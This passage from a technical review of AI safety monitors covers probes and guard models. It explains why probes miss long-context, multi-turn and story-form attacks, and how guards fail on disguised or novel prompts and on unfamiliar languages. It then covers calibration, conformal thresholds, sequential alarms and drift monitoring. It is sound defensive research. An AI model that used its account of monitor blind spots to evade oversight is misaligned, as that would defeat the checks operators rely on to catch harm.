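| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over tokens, larger version | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
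| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe gives each token j a score s_j and averages the scores over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ s_j

Suppose each of an attack's 100 tokens scores 8 and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average score is 3, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the attack.

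An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token a second score, a_j, and uses it to weight the average:

f = Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j)

If a_j is 5 for the attack tokens and 0 for the rest, each attack token gets about 148 times as much weight as each of the others. In the short prompt, the attack gets over 99% of the weight. In the long one, the other 899,900 tokens reduce its share to 1.6%, and f is −1.84. Training on short prompts does little to widen the gap in a_j between the two kinds of token.

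Taking the highest score removes the dilution:

f = max s_j

An attack then produces the same f however much text surrounds it. But a long input also has more tokens that could score high by accident. If each harmless token has a probability p of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.02% for 200 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but the table still shows that false alarms increase with length. The actual probes add up several maxima, each from its own learned scoring rule, and the version with 20 rules flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

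The selected probe combines the two ideas. It takes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

f = max over t of [ Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j) ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, as Anthropic's probe for Claude does, prevents a single stray high score from raising an alarm, but a run of attack tokens still raises one.

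The test of long attacks was small, probably with only 231 attacks, because nearly all the miss rates are multiples of 1/231. If so, the selected probe missed 7 attacks, Flash 14 and Pro 31. Chance could explain the probe's lead over Flash, but not its lead over Pro.

An automated search supports the redesign. A language model proposed and tested about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones also took maxima over tokens. The search's final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs.

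Training on long inputs worked just as well. The attention probe that had missed 88% of long attacks missed 1.3% after Kramár and colleagues added long examples to its training data. This made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and have to be moved in and out. The extra expense doesn't recur with each conversation, so it may be acceptable to an operator training a single probe. It is much harder to accept for researchers who train 100 copies of every design.

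### What the redesign did not fix

The selected probe did worst on attacks spread over several turns and attacks rewritten as stories, missing 26% and 42% of them respectively. The attention probe with long training data did about as badly, missing 29% and 36%, so neither repair worked for these changes. The multi-turn result may reflect a lack of examples, since the training data contained only 41 such attacks.

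A linear probe that uses the highest value of a running average missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks and 14% of the stories, probably because it flags nearly anything that touches on hacking. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe.

The error rates also depend on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. When the researchers counted a missed attack a fifth as heavily, the selected design flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed 10% of the long attacks and 70% of the stories.

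Large judges had trouble with some of the same changes. Flash flagged 20% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, and Flash Lite missed over half of the long attacks.

### Guard models on newer attacks

Prompts written after a text classifier was trained provide a similar test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The table shows accuracy for six of the guards.

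| | Parameters | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 66.2% | 27.6% |

Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Over a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything scores better on the public set. Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so recall on each set can be estimated. Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent fall of 26 points is almost entirely an effect of the mix. Qwen3Guard's recall, however, fell from about 90% on the public prompts to about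 30% on the new ones.

Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts, though the data can't confirm this. The new set is also small, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, one prompt comes from someone who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database, and it isn't obviously wrong for a guard to let this through.

Larger models did not consistently hold up better when inputs changed. The smaller Llama Guard was more accurate than the larger one on both sets, and the two ShieldGemma models were nearly equal on the new prompts.

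A second test used attacks from live traffic. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed at the end of March 2026. Over the next three months, they identified six threats that the guard had missed. Three were disguised using classical Chinese, role play or mathematical notation. The other three involved topics the guard had never learned, which were gambling, misinformation about physical dangers and misinformation about territorial claims. The table averages the published F1 scores over the six threats and over six general safety benchmarks.

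| | Parameters | General benchmarks | New threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 83.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 86.9 | 57.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 72.9 |
| Sangfor, at release | 1.7 billion | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Sangfor, after six rounds of retraining | 1.7 billion | 86.8 | 97.9 |

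Here the larger guards did lose less. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng guard lost 15 points and the 0.6-billion-parameter one lost 29. But the small guard that had examples of the threats beat every larger guard that had none. The comparison favours Sangfor, which chose the threats and sells the guard. The score at release is also low because the researchers picked threats that had got past the guard.

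Size did not help with territorial claims, where the three Qwen guards scored 27, 14 and 21 in order of size. Whether a claim about a border counts as misinformation depends on whose policy the guard enforces, so general knowledge isn't enough to classify it. A fixed student has the same problem when its policy is revised.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a guard miss more harmful prompts or flag more harmless ones. At release, Sangfor's guard caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. On role play, it caught 97% of the harmful prompts but flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

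Each round of retraining took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and used about 4,000 synthetic examples, of which the system kept 50% to 70%. The retrained guard had F1 scores between 92 and 97 on versions of the three disguises that the researchers reproduced from published attacks. Training on one threat helped much less with the next. After five rounds on other threats, the score on mathematical notation had risen only from 58 to 69, and a round on mathematical notation itself then raised it to 97. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes somebody to notice and confirm a threat.

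### Languages the guard was not taught

A guard trained to apply a policy in one language can often apply it in another if its underlying model was pretrained on both. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained two guards on safety data in 13 languages and tested them on 11 others, including Thai, Hausa and Icelandic. Both guards were built on encoders pretrained on text in 100 languages. Averaged over six benchmarks, the guard with 279 million parameters had an F1 of 83.7 in English and 81.5 in the 11 languages left out of the safety data. The guard with 560 million parameters scored 86.3 and 84.8.

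Neither guard lost much performance, and the larger one lost slightly less. But these tests used machine translation, which tends to keep a harmful request recognisably close to the English original. On a collection of naturally occurring, culturally specific cases, the larger guard scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested whether a guard scores hateful statements without slurs above harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences, which were in 11 languages. The table shows AUROC.

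| | Nine languages, average | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

More parameters helped a lot in nine languages but very little in Arabic and Hindi, where the small guard was weakest. The larger Qwen guard missed 63% of the hateful Arabic statements, while the small one missed 50%. The task was possible, since individual native speakers separated the cases with balanced accuracies of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

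PolyGuard's training had included both languages, so nominal coverage wasn't enough. It may have learned Hindi mainly in its usual script. A separate toxicity classifier, built on the same kind of encoder as the larger CREST guard, reached 0.64 on the romanised Hindi, ahead of all three guards. (The guards' developers built them to judge requests to a language model, so hate speech is outside their main purpose.)

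All three guards flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed between 40% and 77% of the hateful statements in Hindi. An operator who tracked only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the guards worked best in Hindi.

Other tests give mixed results on whether size helps. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards in Southeast Asian languages, reports that larger guards consistently beat smaller ones. It also reports that general models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and no safety-classification training beat all the smaller guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) finds that size predicts the kind of mistake. In that study, the guards that let too much through after translation all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open models with 17 to 30 billion tended to block too much.

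Training data can close much of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages, whose average F1 in the Indian languages was only about 0.01 below its F1 in English. Carelessly chosen data can also create a gap. If most of the non-Latin text in the training set is harmful, a guard may learn to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes multilingual data built to remove this shortcut.

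### Too little data or too small a model?

These results bear on a disagreement about why small monitors fail on unfamiliar inputs. One view is that the training data didn't cover such inputs, so the solution is to collect or generate the missing examples. The other is that a small model lacks the general knowledge to recognise a form of harm that wasn't in its training data, so it will keep missing each new form until examples of it are added.

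The most direct evidence for the first view comes from *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, detect harmful replies, and judge whether a reply followed the user's instruction. In all three tasks, a probe typically needed only 7 to 11 examples of any one kind of conversation to get half of the available improvement on that kind.

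How well a probe generalized from one kind of example to others depended on the task. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction following. When the model that generated the training examples was given no information about the test conversations, the instruction probe reached only 0.71, even with 590 examples. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on conversations from the test distributions, so it had enough capacity but had lacked the right examples.

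But the instruction task wasn't learnable at all from the activations of a model with 1 billion parameters. A probe can use only the information that the monitored model has computed, so it has less to work with on a small model than on a large one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs transferred strongly between English and Chinese, even when trained in only one of the two. This is presumably because the monitored model had already done most of the translation.

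The capacity view has broader but less direct support. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, finds that detection consistently improves with size within a family of guards. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) finds the same for failures unlike those in the guards' training data. But in that study, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters, paired with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, did at least as well as a guard 20 times its size. Comparisons within a family also don't fully isolate capacity, since a larger base model has usually learned more from its pretraining text.

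A better choice of training examples can sometimes make up for a monitor's small size. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter guard trained on the same safety cases in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. The guard was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both now old, on log formats and policies it had not been trained on. The paper doesn't claim this for entirely new kinds of harm.

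The data view seems right about changes that an operator can identify. Small monitors failed on long inputs, a known disguise and a new topic until somebody supplied examples, and then did well without being made larger. A better formula also let them handle long inputs without new data or a larger model. Size matters more before anyone has identified the change, when a larger guard will probably miss less. Even then the benefit is unreliable, since the 8-billion-parameter guards averaged F1 scores of only 66 and 73 on Sangfor's new threats.

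The two explanations also overlap, because developers increasingly use large models to write the missing examples. Sangfor's system had to learn 15 threats in its first months. It failed on one, an attack in a language with little online text, and the company's security staff had to take over. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the large models that generate the training data, which are weak in such languages.

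## How reliability is checked before and during deployment

Some checks of a monitor's reliability use labelled cases and can run before launch. Others have to run on live traffic, where nobody knows in advance which conversations are harmful.

### Calibration

A monitor is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the conversations it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration matters when people or programs treat the score as a probability, as in a cascade that escalates every conversation scored between 0.2 and 0.8.

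The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the monitor's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability the monitor gave to the verdict it chose, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 80% of them right. It gives another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% of those right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13, or 13%.

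*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on public benchmarks and found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 11.4% and 28.5%. The guards were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Calibration was worse on prompts written to get past safeguards, where WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

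Newer guards are not much better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text by how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain its words. The table shows six of the 13. The middle column covers harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| | Average ECE | ECE on harmless lookalikes | Average AUPRC |
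|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.6% | 34.4% | 0.927 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 14.2% | 26.3% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 13.8% | 23.5% | 0.941 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 10.9% | 23.8% | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.873 |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion | 8.8% | 15.1% | 0.927 |

The smallest Qwen guard is worse calibrated than the larger ones, most clearly on the harmless lookalikes, but size explains only part of the miscalibration. Calibration is also only weakly related to ranking. Llama Guard 3, for example, has one of the lowest ECEs in the table but also the lowest AUPRC.

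A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a monitor useful. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a monitor that assigns every conversation a 0.1% probability of being harmful has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Harmless conversations also dominate the average on live traffic, so an operator should calculate ECE separately for high-scoring conversations.

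### Temperature scaling

Temperature, which is also used in distillation, can reduce overconfidence in a finished monitor. Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled cases, then divide every logit by T. At T = 6, a logit of 6 becomes 1, and the probability falls from 99.8% to 73%. Dividing by T doesn't change the ranking of cases, so AUPRC stays the same.

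Temperature scaling works well when the labelled cases resemble those the monitor will process. *Safety-Flag* (2026) used a random half of the data to fit a temperature for each of four general models used as moderators, then tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error fell from between 12.5% and 19.8% to between 3.5% and 5.1%. The best temperatures were between 5.7 and 8.1, which shows how overconfident the models had been.

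Liu and colleagues had much less success when they fitted the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to others. Eight of the nine guards became better calibrated at judging replies, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. The ninth had been the best calibrated, and its calibration error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that operators should fit the temperature on labelled cases from their own traffic.

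Temperature scaling can't restore distinctions that a monitor's scores have lost. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard trained only on labels with one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and scaling its scores with a single temperature cut this to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at practically 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

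### What students inherit

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that training a student to match its teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. An overconfident teacher can make the student's calibration worse. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered multiple-choice mathematics questions with an average confidence of 74.5% but got only 44.7% right. Its student had an average confidence of 48% and got 26.6% right. The researchers then trained a new student on soft labels from a probe, which had itself been trained on the teacher's hidden states. This student's confidence was 35.5% and its accuracy 29.4%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 21 points to 6.

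A student model can become overconfident when its teacher has information that the student won't have after deployment. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes this problem in on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs. Its remedy is to have the student attempt each task several times, then train its confidence to match its measured success rate.

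More training data doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a small classifier on a large model's labels. The classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it.

Ordinary temperature scaling may be enough to calibrate a yes-or-no monitor. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) proposes recalibrating the teacher before distillation, but notes that this adds little to temperature scaling when there are only two classes. Developers can sometimes recalibrate the student without labels too, by choosing the temperature that brings its probabilities closest to the larger model's. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tried this on a decision model after deleting some of its layers.

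| | ECE |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.9% |
| Six layers deleted | 39.2% |
| Six layers deleted, temperature fitted to labels | 2.8% |
| Six layers deleted, temperature fitted to the original model | 3.6% |
| Twelve layers deleted, after fitting a temperature | 28.4% |

After six layers were removed, the model's confidence was badly wrong but easy to correct. Removing twelve layers changed its decisions, and adjusting the temperature could not restore them. The label-free version of this adjustment also relies on the original model being well calibrated, which many guards are not.

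### Thresholds with a guarantee

Even a well-calibrated monitor needs a threshold, and temperature scaling does not guarantee how many false alarms that threshold will produce. For this reason, *ConformalGuard* (2026) argues for conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold by ranking the scores of past cases.

Suppose an operator has 99 harmless runs and wants false alarms on at most 10% of such runs. The operator records the highest score in each run, because a single high score is enough to raise an alarm, then sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 90th. If a new harmless run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

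The argument holds regardless of how good the monitor is or how its scores are distributed. For n harmless runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. A target of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 harmless runs.

But the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, so it no longer holds if users start to paste in whole code repositories. It also holds only on average over the sets of 99 runs that the operator might have collected. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate will typically be between 7% and 13%, and it exceeds 10% nearly half of the time. Huang and colleagues' 10% target for PrefixGuard has the same limitation. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying under 10% can set the threshold at the 95th score instead, but the monitor will then miss more failures.

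A conformal threshold that limits false alarms does not limit misses. Even a monitor that scored conversations at random would keep false alarms within the limit. To limit misses with the same method, an operator can take the highest score from each of 99 harmful runs and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of those scores. A new harmful run will then stay below the threshold at most 10% of the time, provided it resembles the earlier runs, but attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

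### Deciding when to stop a run

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a sequential decision. After each step of a reply or conversation, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for more evidence. The paper compares a single calibrated threshold with the e-valuator, a more elaborate method that uses the whole history of scores.

The e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad run than in a good one. For a false-alarm target of 10%, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 10. If the ratio is exact, a good run has at most a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, however long it lasts. In practice, classifiers estimate the ratio at each step, and their estimates can be wrong. One version exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% when monitoring mathematics solutions by a small Mistral model.

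In the mathematics tests, the simple threshold caught roughly as many wrong solutions as the e-valuator and caught them earlier, about halfway through. Across the tests, its false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits. The researchers also used the threshold to limit misses, which the e-valuator can't do, and the miss rate stayed within the limits too. Keeping the miss rate low led to many false alarms.

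The quality of the scores mattered more than the decision rule. The monitor caught nearly all of one set of harmful replies when its scores came from a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier trained to judge unfinished text. On recorded attacks, scored by Llama Guard, recall stayed below 80%. Schirmer and colleagues also tried the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, these caught around half of the wrong solutions, while a separate 7-billion-parameter scorer caught over 90%.

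### Why misses are hard to count

Reviewers can check every alarm, or a sample of them, so an operator soon learns how many are false. Misses are harder to find because they are among the unflagged conversations, which may number a million.

If reviewers read 3,000 randomly drawn unflagged conversations and find no harm, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the share of harmful conversations among those unflagged is no higher than about 0.1%. If the true share were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In a million unflagged conversations, a 0.1% share would mean 1,000 missed cases. If the monitor had caught 90 harmful conversations in the same traffic, its recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

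To show that the monitor misses no more than ten cases in a million, an operator would have to review about 300,000 cases without finding a miss, which few could afford.

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the million fall in this range, and reviewers read 2,000 of them and 1,000 of the remaining 980,000. Each harmful conversation they find represents ten in the first group, or 980 in the second. Finding five in the first group would suggest about 50 misses there and give the developers useful training examples.

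But if reviewers found no misses in the second group, it could still contain up to about 2,900, more than the plain random sample would leave possible. These would be cases the monitor gets wrong with high confidence. Score-weighted sampling is good for finding mistakes to learn from, but less good for proving that few remain. An operator who needs both should reserve part of the review budget for a purely random sample.

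A cheaper option is to have the teacher re-check a large sample of unflagged conversations. This catches cases where the student failed to copy its teacher, but not the mistakes they share. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their gold set separate from the teacher for this reason. On that set, the Qwen student missed 1,683 harmful prompts and its teacher missed 1,520. If the student missed everything its teacher missed, re-checking would recover only 163 of the 1,683. A large model from another developer would probably recover more, since it learned from different labels.

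Human labels have errors too. The gold labels in that study come from mapping other benchmarks' categories onto the study's own seven, and nobody has measured how often people would agree with the resulting labels.

### Checks on live traffic

A logging-only trial, like the one Anthropic ran for its production cascade, shows how many alarms a monitor would raise on the operator's own users, which no benchmark can. The trial is especially useful for failure predictors, because once an alarm stops a run, nobody can check whether the run would have failed. After launch, the operator may want to keep logging alarms without acting on them in a small random share of low-risk runs.

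A trial doesn't measure recall, because the harmful conversations in it are still unlabeled. To help estimate it, the operator regularly plants known harmful conversations in the live system and counts how many raise an alarm. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent cases, its recall on that kind of case is at least 99%, with 95% confidence.

When Shire and Kim tested a Mistral update, a probe's recall halved while its false alarms fell. Planted cases would have revealed the drop in recall. They also test the whole monitoring process, including whether an alarm reaches a person. However, they cover only attacks the operator already knows about, and they are useless as a test once they have entered the training data.

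An operator can also watch for drift in the traffic. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from label drift, a change in the mix of predictions, and concept drift, a change in the correct answer for the same input. True labels are rarely available during deployment, so many systems track data and label drift instead of measuring accuracy. For example, a system might raise an alarm if the share of flagged prompts doubles from one week to the next.

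Alarms that respond to changes in the inputs are easy to set up but hard to interpret. Traffic may change because students return to university in September, with no effect on the monitor's accuracy. A revised policy can make many verdicts wrong without changing the inputs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore argue for testing whether the error rate has risen and ignoring harmless changes.

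An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day will almost certainly get at least one false alarm within 100 days, if the days are independent. Confidence bounds that remain valid at all times together address this problem, so the operator can check as often as necessary. This method still needs true labels, though they may arrive late.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Human labels are expensive, while a large model can label thousands of cases overnight. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. A machine labels a large sample, people label a small one, and the small sample is used to correct the machine's errors:

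estimated risk = η × M + (H − η × m)

M is the monitored model's error rate on the large sample, based on the machine's labels. H and m are the model's error rates on the small sample, based on the people's labels and the machine's labels, respectively. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine's labels.

Suppose a monitor's error rate on the large sample is 2% according to the machine's labels. On the small sample, its error rate is 5% according to human labels and 3% according to the machine's. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%.

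Poor machine labels make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average because the correction removes the bias they introduce. The method chooses η from past data to keep this noise low, so it relies less on machine labels that correlate weakly with the human ones. The machine labeller could be a student's own teacher, since the human labels correct for mistakes that teacher and student share.

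The method averages these estimates over all the time since launch to get the running risk. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on running risk > upper bound on risk before launch + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. If the true running risk never exceeds the pre-launch risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. The proof makes no assumptions about how the traffic changes or how good the machine labels are. In most of the experiments δ was 25%, which is rather high for an alarm that may trigger expensive retraining.

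Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human label and 15 machine labels per time step. The table shows when each method raised its alarm.

| | Risk passes the limit | Human labels only | Human and machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, images getting noisier | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Language model, questions getting harder | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

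In the image test, a method that used only machine labels never raised an alarm. Combining machine labels with human labels gives a modest gain over human labels alone, and the size of the gain depends on the labeller. In the language-model test, the alarm came at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter labeller and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Using GPT-4.1 cut the delay by about a third compared with human labels alone.

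The method is harder to use for safety monitors because it averages risk since launch, so a long good record hides a recent failure. If a monitor has an error rate of 5% for 200 days and then 15%, the running average takes another 200 days to reach 10%. An operator could restart the average every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The rarity of harm is a bigger obstacle. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor's recall falls from 90% to zero, its overall error rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points. Detecting such a small change would take a very large number of human labels. Applying the method only to traffic where harm is common, such as conversations that scored near the threshold, would be more practical, but it would again leave out harmful conversations that the monitor confidently scored as safe.

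### Recalibrate, retrain or fall back

When a check raises an alarm, the operator needs to know whether the monitor has become worse at ranking cases or its scores have only shifted. A few hundred newly labelled cases from current traffic can be enough to show which.

| What the fresh labels show | Response |
|---|---|
| The ranking is as good as before, but the alarm rate or confidence has moved | Reset the threshold, and refit the temperature if anything uses the scores as probabilities |
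| The ranking is worse on a kind of input that the operator can identify | Collect or generate examples and retrain |
| The policy has changed, so old labels are wrong | Relabel and retrain, with a large model applying the new policy until then |
| The ranking is worse and nobody knows why | Send more traffic to a larger model while people investigate |

Recalibration takes by far the least work of the possible responses, so it makes sense to try it first. It was enough for the model with six deleted layers in *Sirius-Tiamat* and for most of the probes that Shire and Kim tested after model updates. It can't help when harmful cases score below harmless ones, because neither a temperature nor a new threshold changes their order.

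While the small monitor is being retrained, the operator of a cascade can lower the first threshold to send more conversations to the larger model. If the first stage costs almost nothing, raising the share it escalates from 5% to 25% makes the cascade five times as expensive, but still only a quarter as expensive as running the larger model on everything. If even the small monitor's low scores have become unreliable, the larger model has to read all the traffic until retraining is finished.

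Before relying on the larger model as a judge, the operator should test it on the cases that the small one got wrong. Large guards also did poorly on some of the new threats in Sangfor's tests, and a judge that misses the same cases as the small model would not help. For an agent that can delete data or send money, pausing the riskiest actions may be safer than relying on either model.

A retrained monitor produces different scores, so the old conformal threshold's guarantee no longer holds. The operator has to set a new threshold on cases that weren't used in the retraining, then repeat the test on the gold set to check that learning the new threat hasn't made the monitor worse at detecting the old ones. The operator can then run the new monitor beside the old one for a few days, with only the old one able to block, to find any remaining problems before the switch.
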